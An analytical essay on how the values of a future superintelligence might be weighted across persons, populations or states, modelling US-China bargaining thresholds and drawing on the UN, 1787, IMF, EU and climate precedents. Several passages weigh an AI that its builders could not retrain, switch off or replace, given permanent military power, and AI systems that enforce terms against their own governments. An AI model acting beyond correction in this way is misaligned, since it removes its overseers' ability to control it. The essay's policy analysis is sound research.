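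The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that if people accept a government's authority only because its own power has made them accept it, their acceptance does not help to justify that power. He suggested testing for this by asking whether they would keep the belief if they understood how they came to hold it. An AI could apply this test to the woman by working out how she would respond to a full account of her schooling, including who chose the lessons and why. The AI would discount her loyalty if she would feel cheated, and keep counting it if she would not mind.

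Some political attitudes would probably fail. In another Chinese experiment, researchers showed people television news from before and after the government changed its policy on an issue. Viewers moved towards whichever position the broadcast favoured, and the effect lasted at least two days. Someone who would follow the government to either side of an issue seems to value following or trusting it more than either policy. An AI that knows this can ask whether the trust would survive better information.

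The test is weaker against thorough indoctrination, which can include teaching people why they should not resent it. The test also applies outside authoritarian countries, since democratic schools teach children to value elections and parents in every country teach religion. A designer who applied it only to authoritarian countries would be assuming that values learned elsewhere are sound. Applying it to everyone is fairer, but many ordinary attachments might fail it, including some that people are glad to have.

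A government has good reason to refuse the person rule if it expects its citizens' extrapolated wishes to differ from its own. China's leaders would give up control of their country's whole weight to a calculation they can't direct, which might find that most citizens would prefer other leaders. They could also interfere with the evidence an AI needs about each person by withholding records, forbidding interviews or stepping up political education before the closing date. The terms on which a ruling party would accept the person rule anyway depend on what it could get without a deal.

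### The governments' own case

Authoritarian governments seldom admit that they don't represent their people. In a 2021 white paper on what it calls "whole-process people's democracy", China's government argued that elections are a small part of democracy. It said that a government represents people if it consults them continually, plans for the long term and delivers what they need, but not if politicians court voters once every few years and then ignore them. China's leaders can point to the hundreds of millions of people who have escaped extreme poverty under their rule.

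The claim that an authoritarian government can speak for its citizens has some philosophical support. Rawls's "decent" peoples need not be democratic, though a government that jails peaceful dissenters would not meet his conditions. Even the lower survey estimates suggest that Xi has the support of a majority, which many elected leaders lack. But a government confident of its people's support has little reason to punish them for expressing opposition. It should also expect that if an AI consulted them directly, they would give much the same answers as the government.

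A better argument is that an American company might do the extrapolating, and a Chinese official could fairly ask why that company's model of a billion Chinese minds deserves more trust than their own government. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can use the claim to ignore what people actually say. Yudkowsky distrusted politicians who spoke for Fred in this way, and the same suspicion applies to AI developers. This is a reason to let several countries inspect the method and test its predictions, but it isn't much of a reason to rely on a government, which claims to know its people's wishes with far less evidence.

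Elected governments misstate their citizens' values as well. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 34% of the vote on a turnout of 60%, so about one registered voter in five chose the party that formed the government. Children could not vote, nor could most convicted prisoners or most foreign residents from outside Ireland and the Commonwealth. If the British government spoke for the whole nation, everyone's weight would go to positions that only a minority had voted for.

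Democracies still have two important advantages. Opponents can publish their objections, so an AI could at least see what the government's version left out, and voters can replace a government that misrepresents them. The second advantage nearly disappears if the AI's target cannot be corrected later, because an election in 2029 could not change the values that the government entered in 2027.

### Discounts, samples and assemblies

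If unrepresentative governments are the problem, designers could give them less weight. They would have to cut it drastically. With autocracies at 74% of the world's people and democracies at 26%, multiplying the weight of every autocracy by the three-fifths of 1787 would leave autocratic governments with

(0.6 × 74) ÷ (0.6 × 74 + 26) ≈ 63%

of the total. To bring them below half, the designers would have to multiply by about 0.35, and citizens of autocracies would then count for barely a third as much as other people. They would still have no say over how their governments used what was left. The discount protects foreigners from these governments at the expense of the people who live under them.

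Someone would also have to set the discounts. If V-Dem's ratings were used, its experts would become some of the most powerful people in the world, since their rating of India alone would affect 17.8% of the weight before any discount. If only liberal democracies, V-Dem's highest category, kept full weight, just 31 countries with 7% of humanity would qualify. The United States would not be among them, because V-Dem moved it down a category in 2025.

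American history offers a discouraging precedent. After the Civil War, freed people counted in full towards their states' seats in the House, so Southern states stood to gain seats even if they stopped Black men from voting. The Fourteenth Amendment therefore required a state to lose seats in proportion to the share of its men it denied the vote. Southern states still disenfranchised most Black voters for decades, and Congress never applied the penalty.

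It would be fairer to keep the citizens' weight unchanged and learn their values from a random sample of them instead of from their government. If 1,000 people answer honestly, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about three percentage points, and the results also show how divided the country is. Weighting such samples by population would approximate the person rule, which gives each person equal weight. This is the main attraction of the remedy, but also the main reason an authoritarian government would have to block it.

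Authoritarian governments can block surveys of their citizens fairly easily. According to China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, researchers have surveyed political attitudes in China since the 1980s, and the party still permits this, but conditions have tightened under Xi. China requires foreign organizations to use licensed survey firms and get their questions approved. A government that knew a survey would help determine an AI's goals would take far more interest in it than in an academic study.

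List experiments would give respondents some protection, but their estimates are less precise. In Frye and colleagues' survey of March 2021, the margin of error was about 2.5 points for direct answers and 10 points for the lists. To get the same precision from the lists, they would have needed some 26,000 respondents instead of 1,600. A larger sample would not remove artificial deflation. List experiments also reveal only averages, so they can't show how one person's values fit together.

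Unlike surveys, citizens' assemblies give members time to learn and argue before they decide, which is a modest, real-life version of "if they knew more". The most ambitious worldwide attempt was the Global Assembly of 2021, whose 100 members discussed the climate crisis online around the time of the UN's Glasgow summit. The organizers first drew 100 places at random, with populous places more likely to be drawn. Local partner organizations then approached people near each place, and a second lottery chose members from among them so that the group resembled humanity in traits such as age, gender and education.

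No government chose the assembly's members, and the selection method came close to giving each person an equal chance. On today's figures, an average draw would give India about 18 of the 100 seats and China 17, and 74 members would live in autocracies. But recruitment depends on local partners, who in an authoritarian country may need official permission to work, or may avoid approaching anyone likely to cause trouble. The lottery can balance the candidates by age and education, but it can't include dissidents whom the partners never approached. Later assemblies that recruit through local partners will have the same weakness, which will matter more if they help set an AI's goals.

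Members face risks too. They discuss politics on video for weeks, and police could easily identify a member from a small town. Hiding members' identities would protect them but would prevent outsiders from checking that the lottery wasn't rigged. A hundred people are also too few to represent small groups. The Rohingya would have about one chance in fifty of a seat, and Tuvaluans about one in 9,000.

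An assembly may be more useful for testing an AI's model of people than for speaking on their behalf. The AI could predict how each member's views would change after weeks of discussion, and the organizers could compare its predictions with what happened. If the predictions were accurate in countries where people can speak freely, that would be some reason to trust the AI's estimates for countries where they can't.

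North Korea would make that trust harder to justify, because its 27 million people can't take part in an independent survey or assembly, and outsiders have little direct evidence of what they think. About 34,000 North Koreans have reached South Korea, where researchers can interview them, but most are women from provinces near the Chinese border, and all belong to the small minority who left. An AI could try to correct for those differences. Its estimate would be rough, but it would at least draw on testimony from people who had lived there, which the government would never present.

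## What the leading powers would gain or lose under each rule

Any government can refuse any of these rules and take its fallback, which is whatever it expects to end up with if there is no agreement. North Korea's fallback is to live in a world that someone else's AI has shaped. The United States and China can each hope to do the shaping, so they have reason to accept a rule only if it is worth more to them than the chance to shape that world.

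Fin Moorhouse works out the ticket's value in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.

### What a chance of winning is worth

Moorhouse supposes that the United States and China race, and that exactly one gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Each has 10 units of resources today. The winner will have 10,000 and the loser 1. The two governments agree on the odds, and each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, which has this property, the loser's 1 unit scores 0 and the winner's 10,000 units score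 4.

At even odds, the race is worth

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

and 2 is the logarithm of 100. Each government would therefore trade its half-chance of 10,000 units for a certain 100. If they agreed to split everything evenly, each would get 5,000, fifty times as much as it needs to prefer a deal. Only 200 of the 10,000 units are necessary to satisfy both, which leaves 9,800 to divide however they like.

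A power whose chance of winning is p would accept as few as 10⁴ᵖ units instead of racing. An even split gives it 5,000 units, which is enough as long as p is no more than about 0.92. The same is true of its rival, so both would accept an even split when each side's chance is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, some deal is still better for both than racing, but it has to be uneven. A power with a 99% chance would want at least about 91% of the total, and its rival would settle for about 0.01%.

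Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to negotiate from roughly that position. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argues that the US should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would get a guarantee of noninterference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits, and would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. In Moorhouse's model, a power that is nearly certain to win has little reason to offer more.

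### The three rules in the model

Moorhouse does not apply the model to the person rule or the state rule, but it extends to them easily. Let f be the loser's share of everything, which is 0.0001 in the model, and let s be the share that a rule would give the power. The power accepts if

log s ≥ p × log 1 + (1 − p) × log f

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so this simplifies to

s ≥ f^(1 − p)

This treats a unit's weight as its share of resources, which is exactly right if each unit's score is the logarithm of the resources it receives. An AI that maximizes the weighted sum of those scores then gives a unit with a third of the total weight a third of the resources.

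Under the person rule, the United States would have 4.2% of the weight, and it would accept the rule if its chance of winning were no higher than about 0.66. China would have 17.0% and would accept if its chance were no higher than about 0.81. Since one of them must win, both would accept if the American chance were between about 0.19 and 0.66.

The population rule gives each nation the same share, so the range is the same if each government counts its citizens' weight as its own. The state rule gives each power 1/193, or 0.52%, and each would reject that share if its chance of winning were above 0.43. At least one of the two must have a chance of 0.5 or more, so they never both accept.

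At even odds, each power needs at least 1% of the weight to accept the rule. This is a low threshold, and the state rule falls only narrowly short of it. If each power had one dependable ally that wanted exactly what it wanted, each would in effect have 2/193 of the weight, or 1.04%, and both would accept. To match its share under the person rule, the United States would need a group of about eight states with identical aims, including itself, and China would need about 33.

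If Moorhouse's assumptions hold, powerful parties might therefore accept such a large cut in their influence, contrary to what the commenter on Arbital said, because a certain 4.2% can be better than a 50% chance of everything. But the two powers could also share the world between themselves, and an even split would give the United States 50%. By its own logarithmic measure, falling from 50% to 4.2% is as bad as losing 27 percentage points of its chance of winning the race. The model shows that counting everyone equally could be tolerable for the leading powers. Whether they would want to do it depends on how much they care about other people and on what other countries can do to them.

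A country's weight relative to its rivals also matters. Under the person rule, China would have four times as much weight as the United States, and the model is built on the assumption that Americans would not mind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, say that states try to preserve their power relative to one another. An American negotiator who mainly fears Chinese dominance might prefer the state rule because it would give the two countries equal weight, even though the United States would have only an eighth of the weight it would have under the person rule.

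Each government's choice also depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. If both think they have a 70% chance, China accepts the person rule and the United States refuses it. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trying to build its own supply of AI chips and was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the American government thought this lag settled the race, it would put its chance of winning well above 66%.

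### Why the favourite might wait

Moorhouse argues that both sides should want a deal early. As the race goes on, they learn who is likely to win, which on average reduces what they can gain by sharing. If the leading side is tempted to wait for a stronger bargaining position, its rival can offer it a larger share to sign now, and both will still be better off.

That solution depends on being able to adjust the shares, and an equal-weight rule fixes them. Suppose each power now has an even chance of winning the race, and next year the American chance will be either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. At 0.8 the United States would refuse the person rule and race, while at 0.2 both powers would accept it. Waiting a year is then worth as much to the United States as a guaranteed 8.2% of everything, compared with the 4.2% it could get by signing now. For China, waiting is worth only about 1.0%,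 compared with 17.0%. China would badly want to sign now but could not give up part of its weight without breaking the rule, so it would have to offer something else, such as concessions on trade or territory.

### How much does the loser keep?

The results depend heavily on f, the share that the loser keeps. The United States accepts a rule if its share is at least f^(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning, and China accepts if its share is at least f^p. Multiplying the two conditions gives a simple test, which is that some odds will suit both powers if

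(American share) × (Chinese share) ≥ f

Under the person rule, the product is 0.0420 × 0.1702 ≈ 0.0071, so the rule can work only if the loser would keep less than about 0.7% of everything. Under the state rule, the product is 1/193², so the loser would have to keep less than about one part in 37,000.

| Loser's share | American chances at which both accept the person rule | American chances at which both accept the state rule |
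|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 0.1% | 0.26–0.54 | none |
| 0.01% (Moorhouse's figure) | 0.19–0.66 | none |
| 0.0001% | 0.13–0.77 | 0.38–0.62 |

If the loser keeps 1%, even a power certain to lose would reject the state rule, which would give it only 0.52%. The powers have the most reason to accept equal weights when losing would be a catastrophe for them.

Nobody knows how bad losing would be. RAND, an American research organization, describes two views of an early lead in AGI. On one view, rivals imitate and invest until the lead erodes, as it has with other technologies, while on the other, the leader can entrench its position permanently. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a leader could reach such a position through economic growth alone. A separate Forethought essay on middle powers gives the example of the United States producing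 99% of world output. All other countries would share the remaining 1%, and China's share of world output could easily fall on either side of the 0.7% line.

A race can also end with no winner. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* lists three outcomes: one country gains a decisive advantage, humanity permanently loses control of its AI systems, or the major powers go to war. Suppose the last two have a combined chance d and leave both powers with the loser's share. Each power's chance of winning then falls to 1 − d times what it was. At even odds, with Moorhouse's value of f, a 14% chance of disaster is enough to make both powers accept even the state rule. If the loser keeps 1%, a 7% chance is enough to make both accept the person rule at some odds of winning.

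Those figures are too optimistic if the shared AI might also go wrong, because the thresholds depend on how much more dangerous racing is than cooperating. If two governments thought AI was equally risky whether they raced or cooperated, the original thresholds would apply.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that either side could win a race without interference. They expect a power that fell behind to sabotage the leader's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the standoff held and each power stayed at its present 10 units, a deal would look much better, because even the state rule would give each power about 52 units (one 193rd of 10,000). But a government that thought it could hide its project, or strike first, would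 still see a chance of winning.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about where the threat of sabotage leads. In a single round of his game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has reason to sabotage the other regardless of what its rival does. New weapons and the possibility of a first strike make this worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers the two countries share, such as AI systems that neither can control.

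### Powers that want everything

All these thresholds assume that a second thousand units is worth much less than the first. This is plausible for a government that wants security and prosperity, but less so for one that wants to spread a religion or political system as widely as possible, because it may value the last star almost as much as the first. Even governments with ordinary aims might become more like this once AI had made them safe and rich, because their remaining aims would be ones that more resources could always advance.

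If value is proportional to resources, a power accepts a share s only if

s ≥ p + (1 − p) × f

which is almost exactly its chance of winning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* proposes the same standard for disputes in general, dividing a compromise according to each side's chance of winning an all-or-nothing fight. At even odds, the United States and China would each demand half, leaving nothing for the other 79% of humanity. The United States would accept the person rule only if its chance of winning were below about 4%, and China only if its own were below about 17%. Since the two chances add up to 1, no odds could satisfy both.

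Dividing resources is also a poor model for many things governments want. Americans and Chinese would both like to avoid the next pandemic, and an AI that prevents it satisfies both completely, whatever their weights. A power gives up nothing on aims like this by accepting a small weight. But some disputes are over a single outcome that can't be shared in proportion to weight. China's government wants to rule Taiwan, and with 17% of the weight, it could lose that dispute entirely if the rest of the world were slightly opposed.

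A power should therefore ask how many people elsewhere share its aims. If a third of humanity cares about free speech as much as Americans do, free speech gets far more weight than the Americans' own 4.2%. The model's estimate of how well a government would do under the person rule is too low if its aims are popular abroad and too high if they are not.

### Who is "China" in a negotiation?

So far we have assumed that each government counts all its citizens' weight as its own. This is generous to any government, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt it for authoritarian ones. The people who would sign for China might count only the weight that they or their supporters hold.

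If the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party counted only their members' 1.2% as their own, they would accept the person rule as long as China's chance of winning was no more than about 0.52. The range over which both countries accept the rule, measured by the rival's chance of winning, would shrink from 0.19–0.66 to 0.48–0.66.

Most party members have little say in what the party does. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) puts China's governing elite at roughly 3,000 officials. If these officials counted only themselves, they would have 0.00004% of the weight under the person rule. They would never accept that in Moorhouse's model, because even the loser gets 0.01%, about 280 times as much. A single leader who counted only himself would have one part in 8.3 billion under the person rule, and he would get about 830,000 times that even if he were certain to lose.

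| Whose weight the negotiators count as theirs | Person rule | Population rule | State rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese citizens | 17.0%, accept up to 0.81 | 17.0%, accept up to 0.81 | 0.52%, accept up to 0.43 |
| Party members | 1.2%, accept up to 0.52 | 17.0%, accept up to 0.81 | 0.52%, accept up to 0.43 |
| 3,000 senior officials | 0.00004%, never accept | 17.0%, accept up to 0.81 | 0.52%, accept up to 0.43 |
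| One leader | 0.00000001%, never accept | 17.0%, accept up to 0.81 | 0.52%, accept up to 0.43 |

The last two columns show the case where the government speaks for the nation and the negotiators control what it enters. That control is why an autocrat may prefer the population rule to the person rule, even though China's total is the same under both. He might even prefer the state rule, since sole control of 0.52% is worth more to him than one vote among billions.

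An American president would face the same temptation. If the United States entered a single set of values, the president in office at the signing could try to choose them permanently. A president with two years left would otherwise lose that power to a successor. Courts and Congress would make this harder but could not remove the motive.

The leader is probably less stubborn than the table suggests. He may die in prison if his country loses, so his own fallback could be far worse than 0.01%. One part in 8.3 billion of a vastly richer world might also be plenty, by the abundance argument from the first section, for a leader who wants only comfort and safety, though not for one who wants to rule.

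Xi Jinping might also have more support under the person rule than his single share suggests. To accept the rule at even odds of winning, he needs 1% of the world's weight behind his aims, which is about 6% of China's. An American president would need about 24% of America's. The list experiments in the previous section estimated Xi's support at 65–70%. If 65% of Chinese people's weight really went to his aims, he could accept the person rule with a winning chance as high as about 0.76, which is nearly the limit he would have if every citizen agreed with him.

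But nobody can say beforehand what an AI would find after extrapolating a billion people, and this uncertainty makes the person rule much less attractive to a government with logarithmic values. If Xi thought his side's share was equally likely to be 65% or 0.1%, he would accept the person rule only if his chance of winning was 0.41 or less. A government could reduce the uncertainty by asking for a preview of the result, from which it could also learn whether to refuse.

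An AI company's staff would have almost no weight under any of the rules, so by the logic of the table its executives should hold out for control. But a company has no army, and its own government can seize its data centres. Forethought notes that the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic when the company insisted that its AI should not be used for legal mass surveillance. Executives who expect to lose control to their government anyway give up very little by backing the person rule, and some might prefer it to a target their government chooses. Executives also know how the AI works and could write the target before officials understand what it means, so a deal between governments would need to cover them.

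### Countries that cannot win the race

A country with no chance of winning should accept almost any rule. With p at 0, the condition becomes s ≥ f, so the country gains from any rule that gives it more than it would have after someone else's victory. It therefore has little bargaining power, and the leading powers can get its agreement with a tiny share or proceed without it.

Population gives a country weight under the person rule but very little leverage over the decision to adopt it. According to Worldometer's *Most populous countries*, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo together have 8.1% of the world's people. These four countries have nearly twice America's share but make almost none of the equipment that an AI race requires. Countries with real leverage are mostly richer and smaller. Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, and the Dutch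 company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on.

These suppliers would not all want the same rule. The Netherlands would have about 0.22% of the weight under the person rule and 0.52% under the state rule, while Japan would have 1.47% and 0.52%. Taiwan would have 0.28% under the person rule and possibly nothing under the state rule. Taiwan has perhaps the most leverage over AI chips, and it also has the strongest reason to reject the UN's list of states.

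Suppliers can use their leverage by changing the leading powers' odds of winning. If the United States had a 75% chance of winning with its allies' chips, it would refuse the person rule, but if losing the chips cut that chance to 60%, it would accept. A threat to withhold chips would have to be believable, and carrying it out might mean helping China. Forethought thinks middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should be prepared to carry it out. Under its plan, they would support the United States in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, and turn to China if the United States refused. They would also build data centres at home, invest in the leading companies and, later, demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States cuts them off.

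If that fails, the essay suggests asking for something much smaller than a share of the value target. The United States would build its superintelligence so that it refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans could still become as rich as they liked, so they might give up little by agreeing. Weak countries would be safe from conquest, although they would have no say in most of what the AI did.

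Forethought's essay acknowledges that even this could be too much to ask. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or bomb the buildings it runs in, so the country would have to give the AI real military and political power permanently. For outsiders, checking this would be closer to predicting "who would win this civil war" than to inspecting software. Middle powers would also lose bargaining power each year as the United States pulled ahead, so the essay urges them to start asking now.

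### Promises between powers that nobody can punish

A deal that both powers prefer now can collapse if one of them becomes confident that it could take everything. That power would have a strong reason to break the deal, and sanctions or a bad reputation will not deter a country that is about to dominate the world. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of Moorhouse's argument, objects that stronger parties have often broken their promises. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks an arms control treaty on AI would be very unstable, because a few months' lead might be decisive and each side would fear that the other had started a secret crash programme.

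Moorhouse considers several ways to keep such a deal from breaking down. The powers could grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear arsenals. This works only if no single violation can be decisive. They could agree on terms for 20 years and then renegotiate, but a power that expected to be weaker by then would have reason to race before the deadline. Each could install AI systems that enforce the terms even against the government that built them, though its rival would need some way to check that they do. Or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to punish either of them. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

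A common value target could avoid part of the problem. If the only superintelligence already pursues the agreed target, neither government has to keep its promise afterwards, because neither is in charge. A commenter on the forum version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposes that the United States and China build a joint "consensus" superintelligence, partly for this reason. The commenter thinks the powers might need such a machine to enforce a division of resources anyway, so they may as well agree on its target.

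The danger then lies in the period before the shared AI is switched on. Each side has to be sure that the other has no secret project and that the shared AI has the target they agreed on. Checking the target is much harder under the person rule. A government that enters its own values can test whether the AI acts on them. But if the AI extrapolates the values of 8.3 billion people, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a government that dislikes the result can't easily tell whether the calculation was rigged. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to prefer spokesmen, as well as selfish ones.

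Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want to remove the fear of secret projects by making the joint lab the best in the world. Both governments would pay for it and send it their top researchers. Since software costs almost nothing to copy, the lab could give both countries the same model at once, adjusted to each country's politics and values. They would also split the computing power for running it roughly equally, because a great model is of little use to a country with 10,000 times fewer copies than its rival. This would preserve the balance of power between them, but each would get about half regardless of its population, and the rest of the world would be left out.

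Another reply to the forum post is that if the two governments can cooperate at all, they should first agree not to build a superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a halt, led by the United States and China. The proposal relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other. A halt would give both sides practice at checking for secret projects before they had to agree on anyone's values. It would also keep the odds from shifting towards one side, provided it stopped secret projects as well as known ones.

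The two governments have so far agreed on far more modest measures. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 they planned a series of talks, to begin by November. When Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne. Bessent called this a major achievement of the trip. He also said that American labs had to keep their lead, and the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips that same week.

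## Which units states have accepted in earlier bargains

Governments have never had to agree on the weights in an AI's value target, but they have often had to agree on how to weight votes in a body they share. Five such bargains show what large and small states asked for, what they signed, and what the strongest refused to give up. States negotiated all five, so it is unsurprising that the unit was often the state. The bargains are more useful for showing when powerful states accepted equality with the rest, and what they got in return.

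### The United Nations, 1945

The plan that the great powers took to San Francisco in April 1945 already gave states equal votes in the General Assembly and gave each great power a veto in the Security Council. Neither depended on population. The extra seats for Soviet republics caused little trouble at the conference because the smaller states were far more worried about the veto.

Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the opposition. His amendment would have kept the veto over the use of force but removed it from attempts to settle disputes peacefully. The great powers replied that they would not fight to enforce a decision they had opposed, and that even an inquiry could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegates. He told them they could go home and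 report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter.

Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Every delegation had one vote, so the smaller states could have outvoted the great powers. But without an agreement there would have been no United Nations, and the great powers would still have had their armies.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council now have about a quarter of the world's people. India has more people than any of them and no permanent seat. Changing the permanent membership would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five would have to ratify.

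The UN General Assembly makes some binding decisions, mainly about the UN's budget, and the largest contributor eventually objected to equal votes on them. In 1985, when the United States was paying 25% of the budget, Congress decided to cut the payment to 20% unless votes on budget matters were weighted by contribution. The Assembly kept one vote per state, but in December 1986 it agreed that a committee should settle the outline of the budget by consensus, which gave the United States something close to a veto.

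### The Connecticut Compromise, 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, each state had one vote in Congress. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Virginia's delegates proposed a new Congress of two chambers, with seats in both based on free population or on contributions to the treasury. New Jersey's delegates wanted to keep one vote per state. James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked whether the government was "for men, or for the imaginary beings called States". Two centuries later, Beitz made the same objection to treating states as large persons.

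David Brearley of New Jersey mockingly told the large states that if they really wanted fairness, the convention should spread out a map, erase every boundary and divide the country into thirteen equal parts. No large state accepted the proposal, though with equal populations each part would have had the same weight whether the convention counted states or people.

The small states had leverage. The Articles could be changed only if every state agreed, and Delaware had forbidden its delegates to give up the equal vote. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally. The convention also voted by state. On 16 July it approved, by five states to four with Massachusetts divided, a House of Representatives based on population (with the three-fifths clause) and a Senate in which every state had an equal vote. In the 1790 census, the five states in favour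 had about 1.19 million people and the four against had 1.51 million, so a vote weighted by population would probably have gone the other way.

The large states kept representation by population in the House and the rule that tax bills must start there. The small states got a Senate with power over laws, treaties and appointments, and a promise in Article V that no state would lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The delegates also let each senator vote separately, so a state's two senators can vote on opposite sides.

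In 1790, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. By the 2020 census, California had about 69 times as many as Wyoming, and just over half of Americans lived in nine states with 18 of the 100 senators.

### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. Raymond Mikesell, the American Treasury economist who wrote the first quota formula, later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, told him in 1943 what quotas the formula should produce. The United States would have the largest, Britain and its colonies about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less than the Soviet Union. Mikesell then found a combination of national income, reserves and trade that came close to those quotas.

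At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, several delegations objected to their IMF quotas. France, for instance, resented being placed behind China. The delegations argued over their places in the ranking, and economic weight remained its basis. Some equality between states survived because every member also received the same number of "basic votes". These made up about 11% of the total at first and fell to around 2% as quotas grew, until a reform fixed them at 5.5%.

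The United States now has about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF and China about 6.1%, which gives the United States roughly eleven times as many votes per person. The largest decisions, including any change in quotas, need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. It began with roughly a third of the votes, and as its share shrank, members raised the majority for amending the IMF's rules from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto.

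In 2010, the members agreed to move about six percentage points of quota towards emerging economies, but because of that veto the change had to wait until Congress approved it in December 2015. In its policy white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), China's State Council Information Office complains that some countries have long obstructed such reforms. It calls for a new division of quotas and for representation that better reflects "the realities of the world economy". China is thus asking for more weight because it is rich, an argument that would not help a populous poor country such as Ethiopia.

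### The Council of the European Union

National ministers in the Council pass most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, gave Germany 29 Council votes for its 82 million people. France, Britain and Italy also had 29 each, though their populations were much smaller, and Poland was to have 27 for 38 million people. France had insisted on equality with Germany, and Poland and Spain ended up with many votes relative to their populations.

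When a draft European constitution proposed to count population directly, Poland and Spain blocked it at a summit in December 2003. A revised version failed in 2005 after French and Dutch voters rejected it. In 2007, while governments were salvaging its contents in the Treaty of Lisbon, Poland proposed weighting each country by the square root of its population. Two scholars at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków had worked out a version of this proposal in 2004, using Penrose's weights and an adjusted threshold.

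Poland had sound mathematics on its side, at least if citizens vote independently, but it also had an obvious interest.

| Weights in the Council | Germany's weight if Poland's is 1 |
|---|---|
| Treaty of Nice | 1.07 |
| Square root of population | 1.47 |
| Population | 2.16 |

Poland's leaders campaigned under the slogan "the square root or death". The prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, argued that Poland would have had 66 million people if not for the Second World War. He was in effect disputing the date of the count. Only the Czech Republic gave the square-root proposal any support, and Germany threatened to go ahead without Poland. Poland eventually accepted a delay to the new rule, which took effect in November 2014. Any member could ask for the old weights until March 2017.

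Under the EU's "double majority" rule, a law normally needs the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. The population test matters because the 15 least populous of the 27 members could meet the first test with only about 14% of the people. To protect smaller countries, a blocking minority must include at least four members. Otherwise, Germany, France and Italy could block any law on their own. Foreign policy, most taxation and changes to the treaties still need unanimity, which gives Malta the same veto as Germany.

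If the whole world used this double majority, a proposal would need support from 107 of the UN's 193 members, with a combined population of 5.4 billion. China and India, with 34.8% of humanity, would have just too few people to block proposals by themselves. V-Dem's 92 autocracies, with 74% of the world's people, would easily meet the population requirement but fall at least 15 states short of 107.

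### Equal emission rights

Climate negotiators have come closest to discussing equal shares for every person on Earth. In 1991, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi argued that everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The Global Commons Institute, a London group that Aubrey Meyer co-founded, turned this idea into a plan called "contraction and convergence".

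Governments would first agree on a shrinking worldwide limit on emissions. They would then divide it so that each country's share moved gradually from its present share of emissions to its share of population:

share = (1 − c) × share of emissions + c × share of population

where c rises from 0 to 1 by an agreed year. The United States, with roughly 13% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and 4.2% of its people, would be down to 8.6% at the halfway point. India would rise from about 8% to 12.9% and could sell whatever it did not use. Meyer's group even allowed for a date after which population growth would earn a country nothing more, a milder relative of the closing date that a value target would need.

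African countries and India argued for the plan on the last night of the Kyoto conference in 1997, and an American delegate replied that it might suit a later agreement. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution endorsed it in 2000. In 2007, the German chancellor Angela Merkel spoke in favour of moving towards equal emissions per person.

The climate treaties did not adopt equal emissions allowances per person. In the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries mostly promised percentage cuts from their 1990 levels, so a country that had polluted heavily in 1990 kept a larger allowance. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also limiting developing countries or that would seriously harm its economy. Contraction and convergence would have met the first condition, but it would have required Americans to cut deeply or buy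 permits from abroad. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own pledge. Governments are not legally required to meet their targets, which is partly why President Obama could join without Senate approval.

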